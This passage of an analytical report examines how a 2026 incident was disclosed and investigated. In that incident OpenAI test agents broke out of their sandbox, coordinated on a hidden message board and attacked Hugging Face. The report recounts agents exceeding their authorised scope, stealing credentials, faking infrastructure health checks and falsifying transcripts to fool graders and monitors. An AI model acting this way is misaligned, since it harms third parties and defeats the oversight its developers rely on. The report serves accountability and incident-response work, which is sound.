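The third party usually has the strongest interest in a quick report, because it may have passwords to change and users to warn. It can also recognise things the developer has missed. Business Standard's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* reports that Hugging Face attributed the whole attack to an AI agent the week before OpenAI said the agents were its own. But a third party sees only its own systems, and it may prefer to say nothing if its security was poor. According to the Future of Life Institute, the EU's Code requires signatories to give users and third parties clear channels for reporting incidents, but these channels help only those who have noticed something.

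Two independent researchers found the activity on the German wiki while searching the open web, according to *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026). They recognised the agents partly by their speed, and public server logs pointed to a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. Such researchers have no commercial reason to protect a developer, but they may gain from publishing a striking discovery, and they can find only what agents leave in public. OpenAI complained that the researchers and Reuters had refused to let it read the findings before publication, which made it harder for the company to correct any mistakes.

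A testing contractor such as Irregular may see more than any single developer, but the developers are its customers, and a report may expose its own error. Individual contract workers face a further obstacle because OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) tells them to report concerns to their own employer first, unless the matter is an emergency or involves OpenAI's employees. The employer then informs OpenAI "as appropriate". A worker's warning about an agent could therefore pass through managers at two companies before anyone considered telling an authority.

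Employees can see the transcripts and know what their colleagues said about them, but they may also own shares in the company and depend on it for their careers. OpenAI's policy encourages staff to raise concerns even when they are unsure, and its September process lets them challenge a decision not to disclose, but senior leadership makes the final decision. SB 53 protects certain employees who tell the state about serious risks. It covers those whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who maintains a package server might not qualify. Once a protected employee has shown that retaliation probably occurred, the company must prove that it had independent, legitimate reasons for its actions.

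Some employees will doubt that this is enough. AIWI, a group that advises whistleblowers in AI, cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws involved people who had reported internally. This shows that using the official internal channel does not guarantee safety. It does not show that internal reporting is riskier than going to an authority, since most people may try their employer first.

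An authority that can demand information has no commercial interest in keeping incidents quiet, and it can compare several companies. California's Attorney General served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, in International Business Times UK, reports that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state's emergency office had already concluded that the best-known case fell below the reporting threshold. An official who has this information could question how a developer classified dozens of events, including some it had never considered reporting.

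But the Attorney General asked only after the Hugging Face intrusion had become public, and an authority cannot reclassify an event it has never heard of. An authority's interest in prosecuting can also discourage companies from being open. When Bonta sued in November, he called the intrusion "only one of 80 known incidents", as CBS News reported. OpenAI itself had counted the 80 cases, and not all of them were cyberattacks. Other developers' lawyers may conclude that it is safer to count fewer cases. This is a good reason to have one office receive early notices and another prosecute, with limits on how the prosecuting office can use the notices.

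A standing panel of outside experts could be more neutral if developers did not choose or pay its members. OpenAI's existing bodies do not qualify, because its Safety Advisory Group consists of its own safety leaders and its Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation. A government institute could host a panel. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* supports giving such institutes more technical expertise and creating trusted channels for countries to share findings about risk.

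A panel would see only what developers or officials sent it, and would probably be too slow to judge a live incident. It would be more useful for settling disputed definitions. For example, it could decide whether forging an activity log counts as deceiving the developer, and publish its reasoning so that the next company would not have to guess.

### Should the developer judge first?

Developers have a reasonable case for making the first judgement. They hold the transcripts, and nobody else could have worked out in May what agents were writing on OpenAI's package server. Early reports are also often wrong. Hugging Face at first suspected that someone had misused a commercial or open model, and Anthropic's first count of its incidents missed one. The rules are also unsettled. In September, The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended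 AI behaviour* (2026) quoted OpenAI as saying that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misalignment. The wiki case also does not fit neatly into the EU Code's categories, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

These are good reasons for the developer to write the first report, but they don't justify waiting until it understands everything. The developer can send a short provisional notice and correct it later, as California already allows. OpenAI worked this way in July, when it published what it called preliminary findings one day after linking its agents to Hugging Face and added to them over the following weeks.

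The developer should still not be the only judge of whether a notice is due. For clear events, such as an agent reaching the internet against the rules, the law could require a notice automatically and leave severity to be argued later. A notice sent on 30 June would have contained a serious mistake, because OpenAI's responders did not yet know that agents had administrator access to the package server. If OpenAI had corrected the notice when they found out on 5 July, an official would have learned, six days before the intrusion, that the problem was worse than OpenAI had thought.

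## What can a company's own post-incident report establish?

A company's own report is good evidence of what its agents did where someone else's records match it. It is often the only source for what happened inside the company. It is weakest at explaining why staff did or did not act, because there the company is judging itself. OpenAI released its account of the Hugging Face intrusion in stages over five weeks, and Hugging Face wrote its own from different logs, so outsiders can compare the versions.

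### How OpenAI's account changed

OpenAI published its first post on 21 July and added updates on 28 and 29 July. Two employees, Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton, gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. The technical report followed on 26 August, with a shorter companion post.

| Subject | First post, 21 July | Updates, 28 and 29 July | Talk, 5 August | Technical report, 26 August |
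|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | A "combination", including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model | The unnamed model was an internal prototype, never meant for release | OpenAI began training a "highly persistent" model on 11 June | Two models at Hugging Face; a third attacked OpenAI's own systems on 19 July |
| Events of May and June | Nothing | Nothing | The message board, internet access and takeover of the package server | Also what staff saw in late May and on 27 June, and the use of Hugging Face tokens |
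| Other parties | An unnamed software maker | JFrog's product; four accounts on four unnamed services | Organization 1 | Organization 1 and the Modal customer in detail, but no total |
| How OpenAI found out | Its security team discovered the activity "internally" | No change | It asked Hugging Face to cancel some passwords | The alert of 19 July concerned later attacks on OpenAI itself |

The number of models involved was unclear for weeks. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that the company had mentioned two models but had called the group "a combination of different models". The technical report put the number involved in the Hugging Face attack at two. A third model took part in the attack on OpenAI's own systems. It came from the same family as Astra, the model OpenAI was about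 to release. On 28 July OpenAI had said that no model planned for upcoming release was involved "in exploiting Hugging Face". That was true, but a reader could easily have concluded that no model related to Astra was involved in either attack.

The first post also gave OpenAI too much credit for detection. After describing the break-in at Hugging Face, it said that OpenAI's security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". But OpenAI's alert came six days after Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI did not connect the two at first. The wording was probably just careless, since the post did credit Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its own servers.

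OpenAI was too confident about motive as well. In July it wrote that "all evidence suggests" the models were "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to the test. In the companion post of 26 August, OpenAI reported that some agents had drifted from their own tasks and were collecting passwords and access for the group. It added that most agents already had the correct answer but, having read how the public version of the test was scored, believed they also had to show they had used the intended software flaw. OpenAI's version of the test did not check for this, so the continued attack on Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

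The most serious omission from the first post was that agents had taken over the same package server about two weeks earlier. OpenAI's responders had opened a security incident about the server on 5 July, so by 21 July some of its staff knew about that takeover, though the post's writers may not yet have connected the two events. SC Media (2026) reported the earlier takeover as new information from the Black Hat talk, and noze's *OpenAI and Hugging Face at Black Hat 2026* (2026) points out that neither company's written accounts had mentioned the message board.

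A talk is a poor substitute for a written report. According to noze, SC Media dated the takeover to between 4 and 6 July, while The Register, another news site, dated it to 26 June. The technical report later explained the difference. Agents took over the server on 26 June, and responders discovered the takeover on 5 July.

A more important difference is whether OpenAI cleared the message board deliberately. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports from the talk that OpenAI "cleared the message board" after the July outage, and Willison, who worked from the video, also says the company deleted the messages. In the companion post, OpenAI instead described the clearing as a "side effect" of rebuilding the server, and said that the leaders of the response had not been aware of the board. If staff deleted the messages on purpose, they had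 presumably read some of them and knew that agents were cooperating. The August version is more detailed and OpenAI had longer to check it, but the company did not acknowledge the discrepancy.

Willison's timeline of the talk includes neither the sighting by staff in late May nor the alert of 27 June. The public learned from the talk what the agents had done in those months, but only from the technical report that people at OpenAI had noticed some of it.

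### What the technical report does well

OpenAI's report is strongest on the order of events. It lists about 70 events, nearly all timed to the minute, and describes the access that agents gained in enough detail for Hugging Face to dispute it. The report is also specific about much of the containment. For example, on 20 July responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages.

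Some dates in OpenAI's account are inconsistent or unexplained. The list of events starts on 20 April, when an agent first wrote a file to the package server, but the main text starts on 8 May and does not discuss the earlier file. One entry dates agents' use of the server to reach arbitrary outside addresses to 26 May, while another dates the first such request to 4 June. OpenAI also writes that staff had reported all work with the research model's family shut down by 23 July, but that it stopped all training and use of that model on 25 July. It does not explain what was still running in between. These discrepancies do not change the overall story, but they would matter if a reporting deadline or a lawsuit depended on one of the dates.

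The admissions are probably the most reliable part of the report. OpenAI had little reason to invent an alert that its own staff had discounted. It also reported that agents increasingly probed their surroundings during one of the research model's training runs, and that training sometimes rewarded them for it, even though this makes the company look partly responsible for the model's behaviour.

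Claims that favour the company need more support. OpenAI says its models' tendency to attack infrastructure "can drop over 100x" when they run with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. That may well be right, but OpenAI designed the test after the incident and does not give the number of runs or the underlying rates. The word "can" also suggests that the figure is the best result rather than the average.

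The whole account depends on the agents' logs being accurate. OpenAI found that agents had sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to fool the automated graders, but it says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. An outsider cannot check that claim from the report, though the parts of the report that match Hugging Face's records offer some reassurance.

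The section on improvements mixes finished work with plans. Under "Changes made", OpenAI lists tools it says it is still developing, such as a way to halt tests across the company. It gives almost no dates, so readers cannot tell which protections were working on 26 August. The companion post is a little clearer, because it says some research was slowly resuming under the new controls while other work needed further upgrades.

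### What it leaves open

OpenAI limited the report to technical lessons. It says it is separately "continuing to review" how it responds to alignment incidents (cases in which a model pursues something its developer did not intend) during training and testing. It gives no end date for that review and does not promise to publish the results.

The company's report leaves out most of the human decisions, such as why staff did not act on the early warnings and who approved the restart on 7 July. These gaps matter more than any missing technical detail, because each decision was a chance to prevent the intrusion. METR (2026) could not fill them either, since OpenAI's investigation was outside its scope.

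OpenAI's two documents of 26 August differ on how much blame the company accepts. The longer technical report says early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the companion post says they "should have". Only the second wording implies that somebody made a mistake, and the post adds that weaknesses in how OpenAI escalated early warnings contributed to the incident.

### Lawyers and paid experts

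OpenAI says it engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, "to validate key findings". Elsewhere in the report, it lists CrowdStrike among the experts "retained to assist counsel", meaning its outside lawyers. The lawyers did not necessarily direct the technical work, and the report does not identify who instructed CrowdStrike.

Companies often hire experts through their lawyers after a breach, partly because US courts may let them withhold work the experts did to help the lawyers prepare for litigation. This doesn't imply that anyone hid something, and it may let the experts speak more frankly to the company. But it can also keep their conclusions from ever becoming public.

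Readers can reasonably infer that specialists from outside OpenAI examined at least some of the evidence. According to the 29 July update, their work covered what the models did in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's networks and the effects on other third parties. CrowdStrike sells its judgement to many clients, so it would have good reason to object if OpenAI had badly misrepresented its work.

Readers cannot infer that CrowdStrike agreed with the report, because OpenAI does not identify the "key findings", give CrowdStrike's conclusions or mention any disagreement. Its description of the work does not suggest that CrowdStrike examined why staff discounted the June alert. A firm that a company retains for its own defence is also not an independent investigator, however competent. The same caution applies to Hugging Face, which said in its first disclosure that it was working with outside forensic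 specialists but did not name them.

### The view from Hugging Face

Hugging Face published its technical account on 27 July, a day before OpenAI's seven-point update. According to the account's summary, which Schneier quotes, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the Modal customer's container while stopping the intrusion, and matched them with records from its own platform.

The two accounts are only partly independent. Hugging Face relied on OpenAI's first post to describe the escape from the sandbox, and OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's account. But Hugging Face had collected its evidence before it knew who was responsible.

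The match of 20 July is the best corroboration in the case, because two companies were very unlikely to find the same credentials, staging account and server address by coincidence. The description of this exchange comes from OpenAI, but Hugging Face took part and could easily contradict a false version.

The accounts also agree on the main route into Hugging Face, through weaknesses in how it processed datasets, and on the end date of 13 July. Their start times differ. The first action Hugging Face recovered was at 02:28 on 9 July, about six hours before OpenAI's first record of agents running code in the Modal customer's container. Hugging Face counted answers submitted to the test application in that container as well as commands, which may explain the gap.

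Both companies concluded that the agents were trying to cheat on a test. Hugging Face inferred this from the agents' behaviour. Adrien Carreira, who helped write its account, said that whenever the agent made a potentially destructive request to Hugging Face's cloud services, it used a setting that only simulates the result. OpenAI had the agents' written reasoning, which showed the same aim but also included acknowledgements that the attack was probably unauthorised. Hugging Face's evidence alone makes the agents look more innocent than OpenAI's does.

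The victim is the better source on the damage. Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with hacking tests. OpenAI describes private files and rows that broadly fit this, but does not sort them by dataset, so readers cannot check that there were five.

Other companies support smaller parts of the account. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) notes that JFrog credited OpenAI in its release notes with reporting eight flaws. This confirms that the package server had serious weaknesses, but it does not show which ones the agents used, because OpenAI's models found some of the flaws during the later review. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* (2026) draws on more than 500 files that the agents had left in public repositories, so a security company without the victim's or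 the developer's internal records could study some of the attack directly.

None of these outsiders could have reconstructed what happened inside OpenAI. Hugging Face's technical account described a single agent, because its logs did not show that many separate test runs were sharing passwords and methods. Hugging Face also could not have known about the events of May and June, the training that encouraged the behaviour, or the scoring rule that the agents misunderstood. The public depends on OpenAI, and on whoever it allows to investigate, for all of this information.

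### Anthropic's count of runs

Unlike OpenAI's report, Anthropic's post of 30 July clearly stated how much the company had searched. It gave both the number of runs checked and the number with break-ins, so readers could calculate a rate. OpenAI says it studied misalignment in "millions" of runs, but its report does not give the number in which agents broke the rules.

The count later proved to be one case short, but it was still useful because readers could see how much the correction changed. The rest of Anthropic's account is harder to check than OpenAI's, because the organisations Anthropic reached had noticed nothing and had no investigations of their own to compare with the account.

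### What a useful report contains

The gaps in these accounts suggest what a developer should include:

- **Two dates for each important event**, one for when it happened and one for when staff learned of it. OpenAI does this for the July alert but is vague about the sighting in May.
- **The main decisions**, with the role of the person who made each one, what that person knew and why they chose as they did. Names are unnecessary.
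- **Every affected party**, counted the same way each time, and whether the company has told them. OpenAI's technical report does not repeat its July count of four accounts.
- **The models, the number of agents and the missing safeguards.** OpenAI names or describes the models and says that they ran with reduced safeguards, but the figure of about 1,200 agents comes from METR and Redwood Research.
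- **The records searched**, how the company searched them and what is missing.
- **The work of outside experts**, including who hired them, what they examined and where they disagreed with the company.
- **Finished and planned fixes**, listed separately and with dates.
- **Corrections to earlier accounts.** ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* repeats OpenAI's first description of a "pre-release" model without the later correction, so a company cannot assume that readers of the first version will see the next one.
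- **What the company has left out**, and why.

OpenAI's technical report covers perhaps a third of the items on this list well. Most of the other developers have published less about their own cases. OpenAI could add the missing items without disclosing how to attack anyone.

### Good reasons to leave things out

Developers should not publish details of a flaw that attackers could still use. JFrog released fixes for its package server on 27 July, according to noze, and OpenAI publicly named the product the next day. Naming it in the first post would have told attackers where to look while other companies were still running vulnerable copies, though OpenAI did not give this as its reason for waiting. This reason no longer applies once the maker has released a fix and customers have had time to install it.

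The privacy of third parties can be protected for longer. Organization 1's user had only let a password leak, and the public gains little from knowing who it was. Imprecise wording can also hurt a company, as Modal's experience shows. Forlini reports that Hugging Face had to revise its account to make clear that the agents had not compromised Modal itself. If victims stay anonymous, though, outsiders can't ask them whether the developer's description is accurate. A developer can partly solve this by giving the names to an authority in confidence and letting the victims decide whether to come forward.

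Litigation is the hardest reason to assess. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in the week it published the technical report, and that other states had asked it to preserve documents. OpenAI has not said that it left anything out on legal advice. Admitting that a particular manager ignored a warning could cost the company a great deal in court, and a hasty admission could be unfair to the manager. But lawsuits can last for years, and other developers could use the lessons now.

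An unpatched flaw justifies leaving out a product's name, and privacy justifies leaving out a victim's, but neither justifies leaving out why OpenAI's staff let the test continue on 27 June. The company could explain that without naming the staff or describing the flaw.

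## What did the outside investigation at OpenAI check, and what could it not check?

The outside investigation at OpenAI provides the best public evidence of how the agents behaved between 7 and 13 July. METR and Redwood Research obtained nearly everything the agents had written to each other on their main message board, and they published findings that OpenAI had not. By agreement with OpenAI, they did not examine why staff discounted early warnings, whether the company's safeguards were adequate or whether its fixes would work. OpenAI supplied all the data and could remove any non-public information from the published report.

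### Three people and six days

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, who was under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR charged no fee, which is its standard policy, but OpenAI gave the team free use of its models for the analysis. Greenblatt and his colleagues estimate this was worth about $400,000.

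The investigators worked mainly from more than 70,000 messages and files, copied from the message board that agents had built on OpenAI's package server, and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

The outside investigators could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had blocked access to the model after the incident and said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could therefore study what the agents had done, but could not repeat the test under different conditions to find out, for example, whether the same agents would have attacked Hugging Face if all their tasks had been solvable.

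The agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions. The table gives the investigators' answers, which they call preliminary, and the evidence behind each one.

| Question | Answer | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part, and did OpenAI mean to release them? | About 95% of agents ran on the research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol | Transcripts, and OpenAI's statement that it never meant to put the research model into production |
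| What instructions did the agents have? | To attack a practice program through one specified flaw; other agents later sent them requests | Transcripts |
| What did the agents do, and in what order? | They set up the main board on 8 July, found working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and broke in on 11 July | Partly reconstructed times, with some technical details from OpenAI and Hugging Face |
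| How did they reason? | Most wanted to learn how the scoring worked, and they knew the attack was outside their task | AI analysis of samples of transcripts |
| Did they conceal their actions? | Yes, mostly from automated systems and rarely from people | AI searches of transcripts |
| Did they work together? | Yes, sometimes in projects involving hundreds of agents | Messages matched to transcripts |
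| Did the test itself contribute? | Yes, largely because many of its tasks were impossible | Transcripts, and an estimate that 30–40% of the practice programs cannot be exploited as intended |

OpenAI asked for the last of the seven questions to be included. It was worth asking because the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. It is also the only question whose answer could shift some of the blame from OpenAI's model to the test.

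### What changed from OpenAI's first account

The investigation gave the public its first clear idea of how many agents took part, which was roughly 700. OpenAI's July announcement did not give a number. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasted the new figure with the "one or two agents" that people had previously assumed.

The count of about 1,200 agents on the message board is more reliable than the count of about 700 attackers. A simple text search for agents that had used the board found 1,196 transcripts. An AI model counted the attackers by looking for agents that had attacked Hugging Face or clearly helped, for instance by searching for exposed passwords. Some of these agents may have joined in only briefly. Hundreds certainly took part, but the exact number depends on what counts as taking part.

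The investigation also changed the explanation of the agents' motive. In July, The Decoder summarised OpenAI's account as agents breaking in "to steal solutions". The investigators instead concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked. They had an AI model classify 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour with the most new arrivals. The model classified about 60% as mainly interested in the scoring system and about 30% as mainly seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

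These categories overlap a great deal. Of the 100 agents, 97 showed some interest in the scoring and 89 showed some interest in solutions or other agents' records. Greenblatt and his colleagues did not have time to check the classifications in detail. The order of events better supports their conclusion, because agents could produce correct answers within hours of setting up the board, two days before the attack. OpenAI's first account was therefore incomplete rather than false.

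Several agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts, because the results would help the group. Others recruited agents that had little time left and pressed them to volunteer. While it was active, one coordinating agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced to it.

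The investigators could not explain why the attack subsided. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all 11 that an AI analysis had identified as the main coordinators. Activity had already fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July. The investigators think some outside process killed the agents that stopped on 12 July. If so, an unrelated event in OpenAI's systems may have limited the damage. OpenAI is best placed to establish what that event was.

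### What the agents knew and what they hid

Agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The investigators found no agent that had concluded the attack was allowed, but they checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this. They therefore have good evidence that many agents knew the attack was outside their task, and weaker evidence that nearly all of them did.

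Only a few agents held back. One recognised the activity as malicious and refused to join. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering (tricking a person into giving access). A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them alerted anyone.

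This evidence bears on whether California's deception category covered the intrusion. Wherever agents explained why they wanted to alter their transcripts, they were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people, which helps OpenAI argue that the category did not apply. However, the investigators also found that agents frequently reasoned about getting past automated security checks, including by faking health checks run by OpenAI's infrastructure. That is much closer to the subversion of monitoring that the law describes. This second finding comes mainly from an AI model's summary of a partial set of transcripts, so a regulator would want to read the examples before relying on it.

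### The dates and the questions

OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. Fortune gave it as 7 to 13 July, as did Greenblatt in a summary the day after publication. The difference mattered little in practice, because almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later.

The investigators saw only one transcript from before OpenAI replaced the package server on 6 July. It came from the agent that OpenAI believed was the first to gain administrator access, on 26 June. That agent found a message board already in use and another agent that appeared to be coordinating others. The investigators could follow July's main board from its first message, but they could not see how the model had come to look for such boards. The relevant training had happened in May and June, and OpenAI redacted some of what the investigators wrote about how it trained and used the model.

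The agreed period also ended before the agents attacked OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Agents had much greater access by then, so some of the most worrying behaviour may have come after the period the investigators studied.

The agreed questions limited the investigation more than the agreed dates did. The period covered the alert of 27 June, the discovery of the server takeover on 5 July and the approval to resume testing on 7 July. But the seven questions were about the agents and the test, so the investigators had no mandate to ask who made the decisions at those points or why. A longer period would not have changed this unless OpenAI had also agreed to questions about its staff.

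METR had published a list of questions for this kind of inquiry the day before it reached the agreement. The investigation left out three topics from that list: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. California's reporting duty largely depended on whether the intrusion showed an increased risk of catastrophe, and officials would need answers on all three topics to judge that.

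### Who chose the data

On the first visit, OpenAI gave the investigators part of the message board and about 80 transcripts that it had selected. They asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts, along with the full copy of the board, which arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, the investigators warned that they could not draw confident conclusions.

On 3 August the investigators proposed a much broader set of data, but said they could go ahead without it if the report explained the gaps. OpenAI chose that option, saying that the full set would take much longer to assemble. During the second visit the investigators tested how much they were missing. They took 100 messages at random and identified 15 about the Hugging Face attack, but could trace only three of those to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that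 the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

OpenAI then invited the outside investigators back and gave them the 1,196 transcripts found by the text search, some of which they already had. This time they traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that had produced them, and six more to a likely author. They concluded that the agents in these transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts recorded a little over 90% of that activity. The rest was missing mainly because some transcripts ended early or had lost short sections when the agents' containers reset.

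The additional data changed the findings considerably. Working from the smaller set, the investigators had mistaken the name of the most important coordinating agent for the name of a phase in one of the group's projects. They discovered only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts. OpenAI deserves credit for providing the data, but it would have been within its rights not to invite the investigators back after the second visit, and they would then have had to publish a less accurate report.

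The final set leaves out messages that agents sent through other services, though the investigators think these were only a small minority of all messages. They relied on OpenAI's assurance that nobody had redacted the transcripts, and saw no sign that anyone had. They worked directly only with the entries that followed the agents' naming convention for messages, about 1.2 million of some 20 million. An OpenAI researcher helped them examine the rest. On a first inspection, fewer than 5% of these looked like ordinary use of the package server, and most seemed to come from agents cheating on hacking tests.

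### Redactions and quotations

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It commented on drafts four times between 2 and 24 August. In response, the investigators made corrections and changes to structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Outsiders cannot tell which changes corrected mistakes and which softened the report.

The investigators had one useful protection, a statement at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing "that was important to our conclusions". If OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let them describe the gap, they could have changed the statement to warn readers. But the statement covers only their conclusions on seven questions about the agents and the test. Information about how OpenAI managed the test could be very important to the public without affecting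 those conclusions.

Most of the redactions the investigators mark concern OpenAI's technology, including how long agents could run, some quantities of data and how containers reset. A competitor could plausibly learn something from these details, so OpenAI had a legitimate reason to withhold them. The redaction about how OpenAI trained and used the research model is harder to accept, because that information could help explain why the agents behaved as they did.

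OpenAI also limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30 excerpts, to protect its intellectual property. The investigators' private report to the company contained more than 100. The investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases, including places where they were unsure what an agent had meant. Readers therefore can't check some of the interpretations, because where an agent's exact words were ambiguous, a paraphrase gives only the meaning the investigators chose.

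Even so, readers learn much more about the agents' reasoning from this report than from OpenAI's. A critical review, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, points out that OpenAI's report contains essentially no quotations from the models.

### An AI model did much of the reading

Most of the transcripts were extremely long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). To read them all in six days, the three investigators would each have had to read more than 70 a day, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack.

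The investigators checked samples of the agents' work, but the agents produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis, and their reports were often hard to follow and did not highlight the most important findings. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators did not notice some of these errors for some time and expect that others remain.

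Bias in the reviewing models may be a bigger problem than carelessness. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The model reviewing the transcript did not make clear that the agent's actions were malicious and deceptive. A second reviewing agent suggested that the first reviewer might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change. The investigators concede that they could not rule out deliberate deception by the model, though they found no specific case of it.

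This limitation matters most for the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people, because a model biased in the agents' favour would be likely to miss evidence of deception. The findings about the size of the message board and the number of agents using it depend much less on a model's judgement. It would have been useful to have an unrelated model review a sample. OpenAI might reasonably have refused to send its transcripts to a competitor, but it could have run an open model on its own computers. Hugging Face had already used an open model to analyse its side of the attack.

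The investigators argue that they could not have done the work in the time available without AI. That is clearly right, though with more time and more people, humans could have checked more.

### Falsified transcripts

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained false entries that agents had deliberately created, which showed an agent doing one thing when it had done another. The ones the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise. The true number is probably higher, because their AI search missed some cases, including one involving the agent that had started the message board.

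Many more agents, at least 20%, showed clear interest in tampering, and earlier searches using looser criteria put the figure at around half. Some tried to delete evidence afterwards. The investigators saw no sign that any had succeeded by 13 July.

The false entries appear to contradict OpenAI's claim that no tampering it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see. The claim could still be true if OpenAI means that agents never altered an entry after the system recorded it, and the false information was there from the start. But a reader of OpenAI's report could easily conclude, wrongly, that the logs were accurate throughout.

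The investigators could not raise this with OpenAI before publication because they had not seen its report, and confirming the company's claims was outside their scope. OpenAI had seen their drafts, and it acknowledges in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the outside assessment "informed its own analysis". Agreement between the two reports about the agents' behaviour is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the two groups had worked separately.

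The transcripts are still useful despite the falsified entries, because they contained the steps agents took to prepare each falsification, and the investigators saw no evidence that agents had manipulated their written reasoning. The investigators also argue that tampering without a trace is far more advanced than these crude tests, so if agents had managed it, the investigators would have expected to find attempts somewhere in between. This argument is good for the period they studied but weaker for later events. Agents had gained control of the machines running the package server by 19 July, and OpenAI copied the message board only on 20 July. The investigators think it unlikely that agents materially changed the board before then, but cannot rule it out.

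The main lesson is that a developer could report an incident honestly and still be wrong. Logs record the output of the agent's tools, so an agent that can interfere with those tools can make the logs misleading. Investigators therefore need records that the agent could not reach, such as network traffic or, as at Hugging Face, a victim's own logs. In a post on 6 October, METR argued that companies should treat the tools they use to observe agents as security-critical infrastructure, because AI models are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

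### Was it independent?

On 29 July OpenAI announced a "third-party assessment" of the models' behaviour that would inform its own report. By 26 August it was calling the work an "independent investigation". The earlier description was more accurate. The investigators did not work for OpenAI or take a fee from it, and they reached their own conclusions, but they did not control the questions, the data or the final text.

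The investigators wrote that they had been aware a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this had "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions. Their openness is unusual and makes them more credible, but readers still cannot know which judgements they would have made differently without this concern.

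Critics in online discussions of the report thought the terms were far too restrictive. Some argued that no other industry would call an investigation independent if the company being investigated could redact the results. They also worried that OpenAI would get credit for openness without accepting real scrutiny, and that the investigators' future access depended on the company's goodwill. Several praised the investigators and blamed OpenAI. One thought METR should have publicly withdrawn if it could not see the earlier transcripts. OpenAI had already announced METR's involvement, so a withdrawal would have embarrassed the company.

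The free use of OpenAI's models is probably the least serious of these concerns. The investigators used the models for the analysis, and METR does not need OpenAI's money, having announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. It still depends on developers for access to models and transcripts, which only they can provide.

METR has accepted similar terms before. Its *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) examined OpenAI's safety tests of a model the company planned to release openly, under a nondisclosure agreement that let OpenAI review and approve the published summary. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it should not be considered to have audited GPT-4 or Claude, partly because it had no right to disclose its findings and lacked the necessary access. The 2026 investigation still fell short of an audit, but it was a clear improvement on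 that earlier work because the investigators saw over a thousand unredacted transcripts and published their findings in detail.

Greenblatt and his colleagues defend the arrangement as an "excellent precedent". OpenAI let outsiders in while its own inquiry was under way, answered their questions and twice gave them more data when they found gaps. It also accepted the publication of findings that made the incident look worse. If the outsiders had refused the terms, the public might still not know how many agents took part, or that some had falsified their transcripts.

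On balance, the investigators were right to accept OpenAI's terms. The critics are also right that those terms should not become the standard, because they kept outsiders from examining the decisions for which OpenAI was most clearly responsible. Whether this was a good precedent depends on whether later investigations get wider access. There has been some progress. On 22 October, METR reported that one of its employees and one of Redwood's had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. The August report evidently had not led OpenAI to end their access, and this time they could examine one of the company's safeguards.

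## What powers would let an investigator check a company's account?

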